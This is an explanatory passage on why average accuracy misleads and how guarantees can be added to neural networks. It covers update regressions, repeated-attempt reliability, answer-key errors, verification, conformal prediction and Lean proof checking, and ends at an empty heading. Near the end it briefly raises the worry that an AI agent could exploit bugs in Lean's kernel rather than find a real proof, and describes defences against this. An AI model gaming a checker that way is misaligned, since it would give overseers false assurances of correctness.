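Suppose accuracy on 1,000 cases rises from 95% to 96%. The old model made 50 errors. If the new model fixes 40 of them but gets 30 cases wrong that the old one got right, it makes 40 errors. The negative flip rate is 30 in 1,000, or 3%, and three quarters of the new model's errors are new to users. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (Cai, Mansimov and colleagues, 2022) calls this share of errors the negative flip impact.

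Published flip rates use different denominators. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) divides by the cases the old model got right, which gives 30/950, or 3.2%, in this example.

Flips are common even when the design stays the same. Yan and colleagues compared two copies of ResNet-152, an image classifier, that differed only in their random starting weights. Each was right on 78.3% of ImageNet images, but on 10.4% of the images one was right and the other wrong, so replacing one with the other would introduce new errors on about 5.2%. Moving from the small ResNet-18 to the larger ResNet-50 cut the error rate from 30.2% to 25.9%. The larger network corrected errors on about 9.3% of the images but made new ones on 4.9%.

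Cai and colleagues found the same in software that turns requests to a virtual assistant into structured commands. A larger language model raised accuracy by 1.3 percentage points, but about a quarter of its errors were ones the smaller model had not made. Ordinary training lowers the average loss regardless of which inputs the previous model got right, so two networks can reach the same average with mistakes on different inputs.

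### Updates to language models

Because a language model's answers vary between attempts, a single changed answer proves little. Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, asked three successive OpenAI models 900 questions, 50 times each. They counted performance on a question as reliably better or worse only if the share of right answers changed by at least 20 percentage points and the change was statistically significant after correcting for testing many questions.

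| Update | Benchmark | Change in average (points) | Questions reliably better | Questions reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | SuperGPQA (graduate-level knowledge) | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Omni-MATH hard (olympiad mathematics) | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | IFBench (following instructions) | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | SuperGPQA | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
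| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Omni-MATH hard | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | IFBench | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |

When Xu and Wu randomly shuffled the version labels, their procedure almost never found a reliable change, so chance does not explain these figures. But they chose benchmarks on which the models were neither always right nor always wrong, so a company whose tasks are mostly easy for both versions should expect fewer flips.

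Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, reports higher rates for smaller, openly available models. On a set of 2,000 questions, Llama 3.1 did reliably worse than Llama 3 on 10.3%, and Qwen 3 did reliably worse than Qwen 2.5 on 12.7%, although both averages rose. These counts are weaker evidence because Cacioli asked each question ten times and counted a change of two answers out of ten as reliable. Chance can easily produce such a change on a question that a model gets right about half the time. The number of questions on which Qwen got worse was also within the range that shuffling the labels could produce.

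Changing only the prompt can have the same effect. *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026) tracks successive revisions of a prompt and describes how the answers a revision fixes can offset the ones it breaks, so the average hardly changes.

It would help to know in advance which cases an update will break. In an example from Sheng and Lu, Qwen 2.5 chose the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, matching the answer key, but Qwen 3 chose the howler monkey. They looked in small open models for warning signs such as low confidence or a large shift between the probabilities that the two versions assign to an answer, but no sign worked best for every task and update. They also sketch a system that sends risky cases back to the old model, but it is only a proof of concept and requires keeping both models running.

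### The price of fewer flips

A developer can reduce the negative flip rate to zero by keeping the old model, so a low rate is worth having only together with a low error rate. Yan and colleagues pursue both with focal distillation, which adds a penalty to the usual training loss:

$$\sum_{i}\big(\alpha + \beta\,\mathbf{1}[\text{old model right on } x_i]\big)\; D\big(f_{\text{new}}(x_i), f_{\text{old}}(x_i)\big).$$

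Here $D$ measures how far apart the two models' outputs are. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 5$, a difference counts six times as much on an image that the old model classified correctly as on one it misclassified, so the new model learns to imitate the old one mainly on images the old one got right.

Another remedy is to average the outputs of many networks. The quirks of individual networks partly cancel, so two such ensembles disagree less than two single networks do.

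In *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training*, Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2026) address updates that add new classes, which crowd the old ones. During training, they add a fixed bonus to the network's scores for the new classes, so the network has to separate the old classes more widely to get them right. They remove the bonus after training. They also train the network to imitate both the old model and a new one trained in the ordinary way.

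| Update on ImageNet | Method | Negative flip rate | New model's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 retrained | none | 6.44% | 30.29% |
| | focal distillation | 2.35% | 30.47% |
| | ensembles of 16 | 1.70% | 25.98% |
| ResNet-18 to ResNet-50 | none | 4.89% | 25.85% |
| | focal distillation | 2.92% | 26.53% |
| | ensembles of 16 | 1.64% | 22.20% |
| 500 classes to 1,000 | none | 9.15% | 32.88% |
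| | focal distillation | 8.09% | 32.69% |
| | margin-preserving | 6.09% | 32.76% |
| | margin-preserving, stricter matching of outputs | 6.02% | 34.12% |

Focal distillation lowers accuracy only slightly when the design stays the same, but in the move to ResNet-50 it loses about 0.7 points of a 4.4-point gain. Ensembles do better on both measures, but the old system must also be an ensemble, and each ensemble needs about 16 times as much computation.

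In the margin-preserving result, the overall error barely changes, but Ricci and colleagues report that the error on the 500 old classes fell from 28.4% to 24.7%. Half the test images belong to the new classes, so the error on those must have risen, from about 37.4% to 40.8%. Whether this is a worthwhile trade-off depends on how much users need the new classes.

Reducing flips does not always lower accuracy. Cai and colleagues had the new model propose several candidate answers and used the old model to choose among them. This reduced flips more than distillation or ensembles did and could also improve accuracy, but it again requires keeping the old model running.

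### Many steps and many attempts

Averages also mislead when a task has many steps and one error spoils the result. If each step succeeds independently with probability $p$, all $n$ steps succeed with probability $p^n$. A 100-step task succeeds about 37% of the time with 99% success per step, and about 61% of the time with 99.5%. Finishing it 99% of the time requires about 99.99% success per step. On a benchmark of single steps, the improvement from 99% to 99.5% would look negligible.

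Real steps are rarely independent, and a system may correct some of its mistakes. If it corrects four fifths of them, its success rate per step rises from 99% to 99.8%, and a 100-step task succeeds about 82% of the time.

*FinancialAuditBench* (Huang, Babu and colleagues, 2026) shows the effect on a small scale. AI agents (models that carry out tasks with tools) had to complete 45 audit workpapers using the records of invented companies. Each workpaper has about ten scored checks and passes only if it meets all of them. Claude Opus 5.5 met 95.8% of the checks on average, but only 69% of its workpapers passed. About 65% would be expected to pass if errors were independent.

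Many systems also have to repeat the same kind of task every day. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, a test of customer-service agents, introduced a score for this called pass^k, the probability that all $k$ attempts at a task succeed. The older pass@k is the probability that at least one does. If an evaluator makes $n$ attempts at a task and $c$ succeed, the estimates are

$$\text{pass}^k = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}, \qquad \text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}},$$

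averaged over tasks. Each formula looks at every possible group of $k$ attempts. With 6 successes in 8 attempts there are 28 pairs. Both attempts succeed in 15 of them, so pass^2 is 54%, and at least one succeeds in 27, so pass@2 is 96%. As *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of banking tasks, points out, reading pass^k as a forecast requires the attempts to be independent and the conditions to stay fixed.

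Success on any attempt matters when something can recognise a right answer, such as a proof checker. Success on every attempt matters when nobody reviews the output. Huang and colleagues ran each workpaper eight times:

| Model | One attempt | All eight | At least one of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69% | 44% | 87% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 66% | 31% | 82% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44% | 18% | 64% |
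| GPT-6 Astra | 44% | 13% | 76% |
| Kimi K3 | 29% | 0% | 58% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 28% | 18% | 44% |

Opus 5.5 passed all eight attempts on 20 of the 45 workpapers (44%), failed all eight on 6, and had mixed results on the other 19. With the same chance of passing every workpaper, it would have passed all eight attempts on only about 5% of them. The share is higher because its failures cluster on certain workpapers. An audit firm could safely delegate more if it knew which workpapers belonged to each group.

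Kimi K3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash have nearly the same average, but Gemini passed eight papers on every attempt, while Kimi failed every paper at least once. Kimi would be more useful to someone who can check several drafts and keep the best. All six models ran at a medium reasoning setting, and GPT-6 Astra's single-attempt score rose from 44% to 71% at its highest setting.

Other recent benchmarks show similar gaps. On *E-Bench* (2026), which tests multi-step work in software products, Kimi-K3 succeeded on at least one of three attempts for 88% of tasks and on all three for 59%. GPT-5.5's figures were 83% and 58%. On *SWE Atlas* (2026), coding agents' scores were two to three times as high on the first measure as on the second. On *Bank-World*'s 25 tasks, Claude Opus succeeded on all eight attempts for 24%, Grok for 4% and Gemini for none. In 2024, GPT-4o succeeded on all eight attempts for less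 than 25% of τ-bench's retail tasks, but the two benchmarks' tasks differ too much for these figures to measure progress.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) track progress on fixed tasks in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each task of two benchmarks. With $\hat p_t$ as the success rate on task $t$, they define consistency as the average of $(2\hat p_t - 1)^2$ over tasks, where a task contributes 1 if the model always succeeds or always fails and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Consistency remained low even for recent models, and overall reliability improved much less than accuracy. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Consistency should be reported alongside the success rate, because an agent that fails every task every time is perfectly consistent.

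### Errors in the answer key

A model's failures are hard to count when some of the test labels are wrong. Label errors like those Northcutt and colleagues found in ImageNet matter little when one model scores 60% and another 80%, but they can determine which model ranks higher when both score near 100%.

Suppose a test has 1,000 questions and the key is wrong for 30. A model that answers every question correctly scores 97%. Another model gives the key's wrong answer to 20 of those 30 and answers everything else correctly, so it scores 99%. This can easily happen if the people who wrote the key made a tempting mistake, or if the model saw the key in training.

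Each wrong entry in the answer key can deny credit to a model that is right and give it to one that is wrong. If a share $e$ of the key is wrong, the measured gap between two models can differ from the true gap by up to $2e$. With 3% wrong, a lead of less than six points could in principle belong to the worse model. Random errors would usually distort the gap much less, but an evaluator who has not inspected the key cannot tell whether its errors are random. A one-point lead at 97% therefore doesn't establish which model is better.

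Wrong answer keys also hide real failures, because developers may blame the benchmark for the last few errors. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) revised questions from 15 popular benchmarks to remove wrong labels and ambiguity. The leading models of the time still failed some of the cleaned questions, including elementary-school word problems, and some of their failures followed consistent patterns.

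Those models are now out of date, so their error counts are of little use for judging current ones. More recent evidence suggests that cleaning a benchmark removes some apparent failures but not the inconsistency between runs. An earlier audit had found errors in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks. When Rabanser and colleagues dropped those tasks, accuracy rose for all the models. The models' confidence also matched their results better, because agents that were confident and right no longer looked overconfident. Consistency did not reliably improve.

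The newest models pass most individual checks but still fail whole tasks. Huang and colleagues left out the parts of workpapers where evidence was missing or contradictory, and accountants revised the marking criteria after comparing them with models' submissions, so wrong answer keys probably do not explain most of the workpapers that Opus 5.5 failed. Auditors who read the failed workpapers found, for example, that some agents had looked only at the most obvious document and concluded that a detail did not exist.

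### Checks to make, in order

An evaluator can start with checks that need only the existing test results and leave the more expensive ones until later.

The best first step is to read the cases that the old system got right and the new one gets wrong. They may reveal an error in the answer key, a real loss of ability or a change of format. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3.9 points below GPT-5.5 on IFBench, but only 0.04 points below when Xu and Wu marked the answers in a way that tolerates small differences in format. A person reading the answers might not notice those differences, but a program that requires an exact format would stop working.

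Next, the evaluator should put a cost on each error. In the example of 40 fixed and 30 broken cases, suppose an ordinary error costs $5 to correct, but two of the broken cases send money to the wrong account and cost $1,000 each. The update is more accurate, but it saves $200 and costs $2,140. For this reason, Rabanser and colleagues weight rule violations by severity and keep them out of their overall reliability score, so that good results elsewhere cannot hide a rare disaster. In their customer-service test, the most recent models broke far fewer rules than older ones. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation.

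Evaluators can then split the same results by group and by condition. Suppose accuracy rises from 95% to 97% for 90% of a system's users but falls from 95% to 87% for the other 10%. Average accuracy rises from 95% to 96%, while the smaller group's error rate more than doubles, from 5% to 13%. In Huang and colleagues' audit tasks, the average pass rate across the 11 models tested was 95% for checking that journal entries were complete and 4% for accounts receivable. Cacioli found that Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 each improved in three of the four subjects tested, but Llama 3.1 got worse at physics and Qwen 3 got worse at law.

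An apparent loss in a small group may be due to chance. Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, accuracy on SuperGPQA's military-science questions fell by 27.5 points, but Xu and Wu's sample included only four such questions. An evaluator who checks dozens of groups will also find some that appear worse by chance, so they should confirm any important loss on new cases from the same group.

If the system's answers vary, the evaluator should repeat the runs before blaming the update for a broken case. Xu and Wu drew one answer per question from each model and compared the result with their 50 runs. The single answers showed 175 apparent breaks. The new model was reliably worse on 87 of those questions, about equal to the old one on 26, and reliably better on 8, while the other 54 were inconclusive. The single answers also missed 115 of the 202 questions that had reliably got worse. Establishing a change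 on one question at the usual 5% level takes at least four runs of each model, and four are enough only if one model is right every time and the other is always wrong.

The last check is to change the inputs in the ways they will change in real use. Rabanser and colleagues reworded instructions, renamed fields in the data and made tools fail at random. Most models still performed well when tools failed or formats changed, but several did noticeably worse when the same request was reworded. A test for images might use photos taken with another camera or in poorer light.

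An update can also make a model vulnerable to attacks on inputs that its predecessor handled correctly. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues, 2024) studied adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has altered slightly to cause a mistake. Image classifiers that resisted more of these attacks on average than their predecessors were still fooled on some images where no attack had succeeded against the old model. After an update, a security team therefore needs to repeat its old attacks and search for new ones, even if the new model's overall resistance is higher.

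These checks may show that the average was a fair guide. The broken cases would then have no common pattern and be no more serious than the fixed ones. Confidence intervals for each important group would rule out a serious loss, and the lead would persist over repeated runs and shifted inputs. Single errors must also be tolerable and not spoil a long chain of work. If even one error is unacceptable, the worst-case loss matters and no average is enough. A postal service could meet these conditions, because a misread postcode usually delays one letter. It would still have to check that the misreadings are not concentrated in a few people's handwriting, since those people's letters would repeatedly be late.

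## Adding guarantees where errors cannot be accepted

A misread postcode delays one letter, but a wrong instruction to a pilot can kill hundreds of people, and a network that performs well on average can still give one. Training rarely produces a network that is right on every input, so engineers who can't accept a certain kind of error have to add a guarantee, which is a proved statement about behaviour, given with the assumptions under which it holds.

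### Proofs about the network itself

A verifier is a program that tries to prove a property of a network for every input in some region. The region usually contains too many inputs to test one by one, so the verifier calculates limits on what each unit can output.

Most verifiers handle networks built from ReLU units. A ReLU adds up its weighted inputs, like the units in Nielsen's digit reader, and outputs the total $z$ if it is positive and 0 otherwise, which is $\max(0, z)$. Suppose a tiny network receives two sensor readings, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each between 0 and 1, and calculates

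$$h_1 = \max(0,\, x_1 - x_2), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\, x_2 - x_1), \qquad y = h_1 + h_2.$$

An engineer wants a proof that $y$ never exceeds 1.5. The simplest method tracks the range of each quantity. The difference $x_1 - x_2$ lies between −1 and 1, so $h_1$ and $h_2$ each lie between 0 and 1, and their sum $y$ lies between 0 and 2. This bound is correct but too loose, because it allows $h_1$ and $h_2$ to both be 1, which can't happen.

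The verifier can fix this by splitting the region in two. Where $x_1 \ge x_2$, $h_2$ is 0 and $y = x_1 - x_2$, which is at most 1. Where $x_1 < x_2$, $h_1$ is 0 and $y$ is again at most 1. The two cases cover every input, so the property holds.

Splitting on every one of $n$ units can produce $2^n$ cases, so a good verifier first tries tighter bounds. Between −1 and 1, $\max(0,z)$ never rises above the straight line $(z+1)/2$. Therefore

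$$y \le \frac{x_1 - x_2 + 1}{2} + \frac{x_2 - x_1 + 1}{2} = 1,$$

which proves the property without any splitting. If the engineer had asked for a proof that $y$ never exceeds 0.9, the verifier could have refuted the claim with a counterexample, such as $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0$. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that the best tools combine these two ideas. They pass straight-line bounds through the network on a graphics processor and split cases when the bounds are too loose.

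Verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. Anyone can check a proposed counterexample quickly by running the network on it, but a method that could always determine quickly whether one exists could also be used to solve quickly every other problem whose solutions are quick to check. One of the competition's benchmarks shows the connection by turning 3-SAT problems into ReLU networks. A 3-SAT problem asks whether some choice of true and false for a set of variables satisfies a list of conditions, and the resulting network has an input that violates the stated property exactly when such a choice exists. So unless P = NP, no method can verify every ReLU network in polynomial time. Verification might still take less than exponential time, because some rates of growth lie between polynomial and exponential.

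### From collision avoidance to image classifiers

The classic test case is ACAS Xu, a system that advises pilots how to turn to avoid another aircraft. A prototype used 45 small networks, each with 300 ReLU units, five inputs describing the two aircraft, and one output for each of the five possible advisories. *Reluplex* (2017) introduced a solver that could prove properties of these networks, which were about ten times larger than earlier methods could analyse. One property requires that a network never output "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching.

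The original proofs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In the 2026 competition, the top three tools settled all 186 combinations of network and property within 116 seconds each. They proved the property in 139 cases and found counterexamples in the other 47.

Each of the 139 proofs covers every combination of the five inputs in its region, which no test set could do. But none shows that the sensors supply correct inputs, or that the ten properties are enough to prevent collisions. Each property concerns a single advisory, so proving that the aircraft stay apart also requires a model of how they move after the pilot turns. An aviation authority would also want evidence on these points.

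The competition's winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks in the main track. The 553 networks in the competition ranged from about 100 weights to 138 million. The largest was an image classifier, and some of its tasks allowed changes to only one pixel. Some of the language models that Zhang and colleagues ranked have 14 billion weights, about a hundred times as many as that classifier.

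For images, engineers usually ask whether small changes to a picture can alter the network's answer. Suppose every colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255, may change by at most 2. A network's certified accuracy is the share of test images that it classifies correctly and for which a verifier proves that no such change alters the answer. Ladner and colleagues give figures for networks trained specifically to make such proofs easier. These four classify CIFAR-10's small pictures, and the verifier had 1,000 seconds per image:

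| Largest allowed change | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| 2 | wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| 8 | standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| 8 | wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |

Protecting a network against larger changes greatly reduces its accuracy on unaltered images. The networks are also hard to compare, because for some images it is not known whether a network resists every change. For changes of up to 2, the standard network resists every change on between 66.0% and 72.6% of images, and the wide one on between 60.3% and 74.6%, so these results don't show which is more robust.

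An image's certificate also covers only the stated changes. It doesn't cover a rotated or blurred version of the same picture, or the next picture from the camera. The evaluator has to use a test set to estimate what share of new pictures will be certifiable, as with any other expected value.

Verifiers are programs and have bugs too. Eight of the 13 tools in the competition gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. An early prototype gave 955 of the 1,135 such answers, but the winning tool also gave one. For most tasks the organisers don't know the right answer, so they can catch a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample. They hope eventually to require each tool to output a proof that a separate program can check.

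Rounding causes a subtler problem, because many verifiers treat a network's arithmetic as exact, while computers round at every step and may round differently from one another. If an output lies very close to the limit, a property can hold in exact arithmetic and fail on the chip that runs the network. PyRAT, which came third, can account for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor.

### Sets that contain the right answer

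For networks too large to verify exactly, NNV, one of the competition's tools, can use conformal prediction, which gives only probabilistic guarantees. Vladimir Vovk and his collaborators developed this method over several decades. In its usual form, it returns a set of possible answers that is guaranteed to contain the right one with a chosen probability.

Suppose a developer wants sets of digits that contain the labelled digit 90% of the time, and has 99 labelled images that the network did not train on.

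1. For each of the 99 images, the developer computes a score, which is 1 minus the probability that the network gives to the labelled digit. A high score means that the network gave the right digit little weight.
2. The developer sorts the scores and takes the 90th smallest. Suppose it is 0.7.
3. For a new image, the system returns every digit with a score of at most 0.7, which means every digit that the network gives a probability of at least 0.3.

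If the network gives an image a 55% chance of being a 7, 40% of being a 1 and 5% of being a 9, the system returns the set {7, 1}. If the network gives the 7 a 97% chance, the system returns only {7}.

The proof only requires counting. If the new image comes from the same source as the other 99, the score of its true label is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th among the 100 scores. The probability that it ranks between 1st and 90th, and so falls within the limit, is 90/100. Ties can only raise this probability. Using the 89th score, which is about 90% of the way through the 99, would give only 89% coverage because the new image's score is also ranked. In general, for coverage of $1-\alpha$ with $n$ calibration images, the developer uses the score at position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$.

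This argument holds even if the network is inaccurate. A network that assigned probabilities at random would also reach 90% coverage, but its sets would contain about nine of the ten digits. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that more accurate models give smaller sets. The proof guarantees the coverage, but the developer still has to compare networks to find the one with the most useful sets.

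The 90% is an average over the possible draws of the 99 calibration images, but a developer has only one draw. The true coverage of the resulting system typically differs from 90% by about three percentage points with 99 images, and by about one with 999.

The guarantee also averages over the new images. If 90% of images are clearly written and the sets cover 95% of those, they could cover only 45% of the rest and still reach 90% overall. A person with unusual handwriting would then get 45% coverage. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, point out that many users want a prediction to be valid for a particular individual, and that such guarantees cannot be exact without assumptions about the source of the data. When inputs vary continuously, the calibration data almost never contain a case exactly like the new one. A method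 that assumes nothing about how similar inputs behave therefore has no evidence about that case, and can guarantee coverage only by returning a very large set.

Developers can calibrate separately for each group they can identify, such as each digit or each post office. The 90% guarantee then holds within each group, provided each has enough data. With fewer than nine calibration images in a group, the formula puts the cutoff above the largest score, so the system has to return all ten digits.

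Coverage also depends on the new images coming from the same source. A new scanner can break that assumption without warning, so the developer needs fresh labelled images to check whether coverage is still 90%.

### A network inside a safe wrapper

Sometimes an engineer can build a system that never makes a certain kind of error, even though the network inside it does. The learned Bloom filter is a simple example.

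A Bloom filter is a compact way to record which items belong to a set, such as a browser's list of dangerous web addresses. It is a row of bits that all start at 0. To add an address, the program applies $k$ fixed formulas to it, each of which gives a position in the row, and sets the bits at those positions to 1. To look up an address, it checks the same $k$ positions and answers yes if all of them are 1. An address on the list always gets a yes, because its bits are already set. Other addresses sometimes get a yes by accident. If half the bits are 1 and $k$ is 7, this happens with probability $(1/2)^7$, or about 0.8%. The browser can check the full list after each yes, so a false alarm only causes a delay.

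A network can learn what dangerous addresses tend to look like, but it will miss some. *A Model for Learned Bloom Filters and Related Structures* (2018) defines a system in which the network gives each address a score. If the score reaches a threshold, the system flags the address as dangerous. Otherwise, it checks a backup Bloom filter, which stores every dangerous address that the network scores below the threshold.

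This system has no false negatives, because a dangerous address gets a yes either when its score reaches the threshold or when the backup filter, which contains all the others, checks it. This is true however bad the network is. If the network is useless, the backup filter is as large as an ordinary one.

The network can save memory. An ordinary filter for a million addresses with a 1% false-alarm rate needs about 9.6 bits per address, or 1.2 megabytes. If a network recognises half of the million and wrongly accepts 0.5% of harmless addresses, a backup filter for the other half, also with a 0.5% false-alarm rate, needs about 0.7 megabytes. The combined false-alarm rate is then about 1%. Together, the network and backup filter are smaller than the ordinary filter if the network takes up less than half a megabyte. A network the size of Nielsen's would take up about 0.1 megabytes.

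*Algorithms with Predictions* (2020) notes that the set of dangerous addresses and the network must both be final before anyone builds the backup filter. An engineer who retrains the network has to rebuild the filter, because the new network may miss addresses that the old one caught.

The learned filter's false-alarm rate is much less certain than its absence of false negatives. An ordinary filter's rate follows from its formulas and holds for almost any stream of harmless addresses, but the learned filter's rate depends on which addresses people look up. If harmless sites start using names that resemble those of dangerous ones, false alarms could rise far above 1%.

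The wrapper works because the builder has a complete list of the right answers and can run the network on every dangerous address in advance to find its mistakes. No one can do that for handwriting, since most of the digits a postal service will read have not been written yet.

### Using a prediction without depending on it

When the right decision depends on an unknown future, a wrapper can limit the harm from a wrong prediction but can't prevent every error. In the standard example, ski rental, a skier can rent skis for $1 a day or buy them for $100, without knowing how long the season will last. If she knew, she would buy on the first day if the season lasted more than 100 days and rent throughout if it was shorter.

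Without any forecast, she can rent for 99 days and buy on day 100. If the season ends before day 100, she pays the lowest possible cost. Otherwise she pays $199, when buying at the start would have cost $100, so she never pays more than twice the lowest possible cost.

Suppose a network predicts the length of the season. If the skier trusts it completely, buys on the first day and the season ends that evening, she pays 100 times what renting would have cost. If it predicts a short season and she rents for as long as the season lasts, her possible loss has no limit. In 2018, Kumar, Purohit and Svitkina proposed a compromise in which the skier chooses a number $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. If the forecast is 100 days or more, she buys on day $100\lambda$. If it is shorter, she buys on day $100/\lambda$.

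With $\lambda = 0.5$, these are day 50 and day 200. Suppose the forecast is for a long season:

- If it is right, she rents for 49 days and then buys, paying $149 when the best cost is $100.
- If the season ends on day 50, just after she buys, she pays $149 when the best cost is $50, which is almost three times as much.

In general she pays at most $1+\lambda$ times the best cost if the forecast is right and at most $1 + 1/\lambda$ times if it is wrong, however wrong it is:

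| $\lambda$ | Forecast right, at most | Forecast wrong, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (ignores the forecast) | 2 times | 2 times |
| 0.5 | 1.5 times | 3 times |
| 0.2 | 1.2 times | 6 times |
| 0.1 | 1.1 times | 11 times |

Wei and Zhang proved in *Optimal Robustness-Consistency Trade-offs for Learning-Augmented Online Algorithms* (2020) that no rule of this kind can improve one of the two limits without making the other worse. Rules that choose the buying day at random have better limits but also face a trade-off.

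A small error costs less than a large one. According to *On Tradeoffs in Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2025), a skier whose forecast is wrong by $e$ days pays no more than

$$(1+\lambda)\,C + \frac{e}{1-\lambda},$$

where $C$ is the best possible cost. The limit of $1+1/\lambda$ times $C$ still applies as well. With $\lambda = 0.5$, a forecast of 120 days and a season of 110, the best cost is 100 dollars and she pays at most 170.

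These limits hold for any season and any forecast, but whether the forecast is worth using depends on how often it is right. If we judge by the worst cases in the table, the expected ratio falls below 2 only when the forecast's probability of being right is above $1/(1+\lambda)$. This threshold is two thirds for $\lambda = 0.5$ and five sixths for $\lambda = 0.2$. The skier has to use past forecasts to estimate how likely the forecast is to be right.

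The trade-off also applies to forecasts that express uncertainty. In *Ski Rental with Distributional Predictions of Unknown Quality* (2026), the forecast gives a probability for each possible length of season. Suppose skis cost $b$ dollars and a rule for when to buy them spends only about $\sqrt{b}$ dollars more than necessary when those probabilities are exact. When they are badly wrong, its overspending can reach at least the order of $b \log b$ dollars.

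### A guarantee of being no worse

Safe policy improvement gives a guarantee about how a new policy compares with the old one. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each situation. Suppose a company has records of what its old policy did and how well it worked, and wants to learn a better policy from them without trying it out first. The danger is that an action may look excellent because it happened to work the three times someone tried it.

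*Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche et al., 2017) uses the old policy as a fallback. The method counts how often each action appears in the records for each situation. If the count is below a threshold $N$, the new policy must choose that action exactly as often as the old one did. Among the other actions, it may choose whichever looks best based on the records.

Suppose a clinic reminds patients of appointments by text, letter or phone call, and its records for one age group contain 300 texts, 240 letters and 60 calls. With $N = 100$, the new policy must keep phoning 10% of these patients, because 60 calls are too few to judge. It can divide the other 90% between texts and letters in any proportion. If the records covered only 50 patients in the group, the policy would have to copy the old proportions for all three methods.

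Write $V$ for the average result that a policy achieves in the long run. The guarantee is

$$P\big(V(\text{new}) \ge V(\text{old}) - \zeta\big) \ge 1 - \delta.$$

With $\delta = 0.05$, the chance that the new policy is worse than the old one by more than $\zeta$ is at most 5%. A higher threshold $N$ makes $\zeta$ smaller because it leaves less room for sampling error, but it also makes the new policy follow the old one more often. If $N$ is high enough, the two policies are identical, so there is no risk of doing worse but also no improvement.

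The proof assumes that the environment will behave as it did when the company collected the records, and that the old policy is known. The old policy is often unknown when it consisted of the habits of a group of employees. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (2019) studies what happens when developers estimate those habits from the records.

Even when the assumptions hold, the guarantee covers only the average. The new policy could serve some patients worse than the old one did, just as a model update can cause errors on cases the old model got right while raising overall accuracy. The guarantee is also only relative to the old policy, so if the clinic's reminders never worked, the new policy may not work either.

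### Checking every answer

A network doesn't need to be reliable when a program can completely check its answers. In 2026, checking networks' answers this way produced important results in mathematics.

Lean is a programming language in which people and AI systems write mathematical proofs. A small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the rules of logic. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes how quickly AI has reduced the effort of writing these proofs. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres, took people about 20 work-years and came to 500,000 lines. Anthropic's AI produced 13 million lines for Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

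On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge released an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the zeros of a function closely connected to the prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines long. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct.

Nobody could have read the whole proof in a day, and nobody needed to. The communities checked four things:

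1. The formal statement expresses the Riemann hypothesis.
2. The code compiles.
3. The theorem that the code proves is exactly that statement.
4. Several independent checkers accept the proof.

*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that all 175,187 files compiled and that the main theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. One of the independent checkers accepted the full proof in under 28 minutes.

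The search for a proof can fail any number of times without weakening this guarantee. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic asked an unreleased version of Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis. The model failed, but it proved that at least 67.2% of the zeros lie where the hypothesis predicts, up from the previous record of 41.6%, and also wrote a formally verifiable proof of this result. An evaluator who scored the model only on whether it proved the Riemann hypothesis would have given it zero, even though the partial result was correct.

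The guarantee depends on the checker. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recounts that in 2026 AI models became very good at finding bugs, and people discovered several in Lean's kernel and other checkers. Some feared that an AI agent might exploit such a bug instead of finding a real proof. Breitner has not seen an agent do this without being asked to. The first defence is to run checkers written by different people, since they are unlikely to share a bug. A stronger defence is to use a checker that has been proved never to accept a false theorem. Breitner wrote one, con-leche, which was among the checkers that accepted the Riemann proof.

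Checking can also take a lot of computing power. Kevin Buzzard's blog Xena describes an attempt to compile the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that ran out of memory on his own computer and needed a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. The method guarantees that accepted answers are right, but not that one will be found quickly, so it suits a mathematician who can wait for a proof better than a pilot who needs an instruction within seconds.

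### Whether the statement says what was meant

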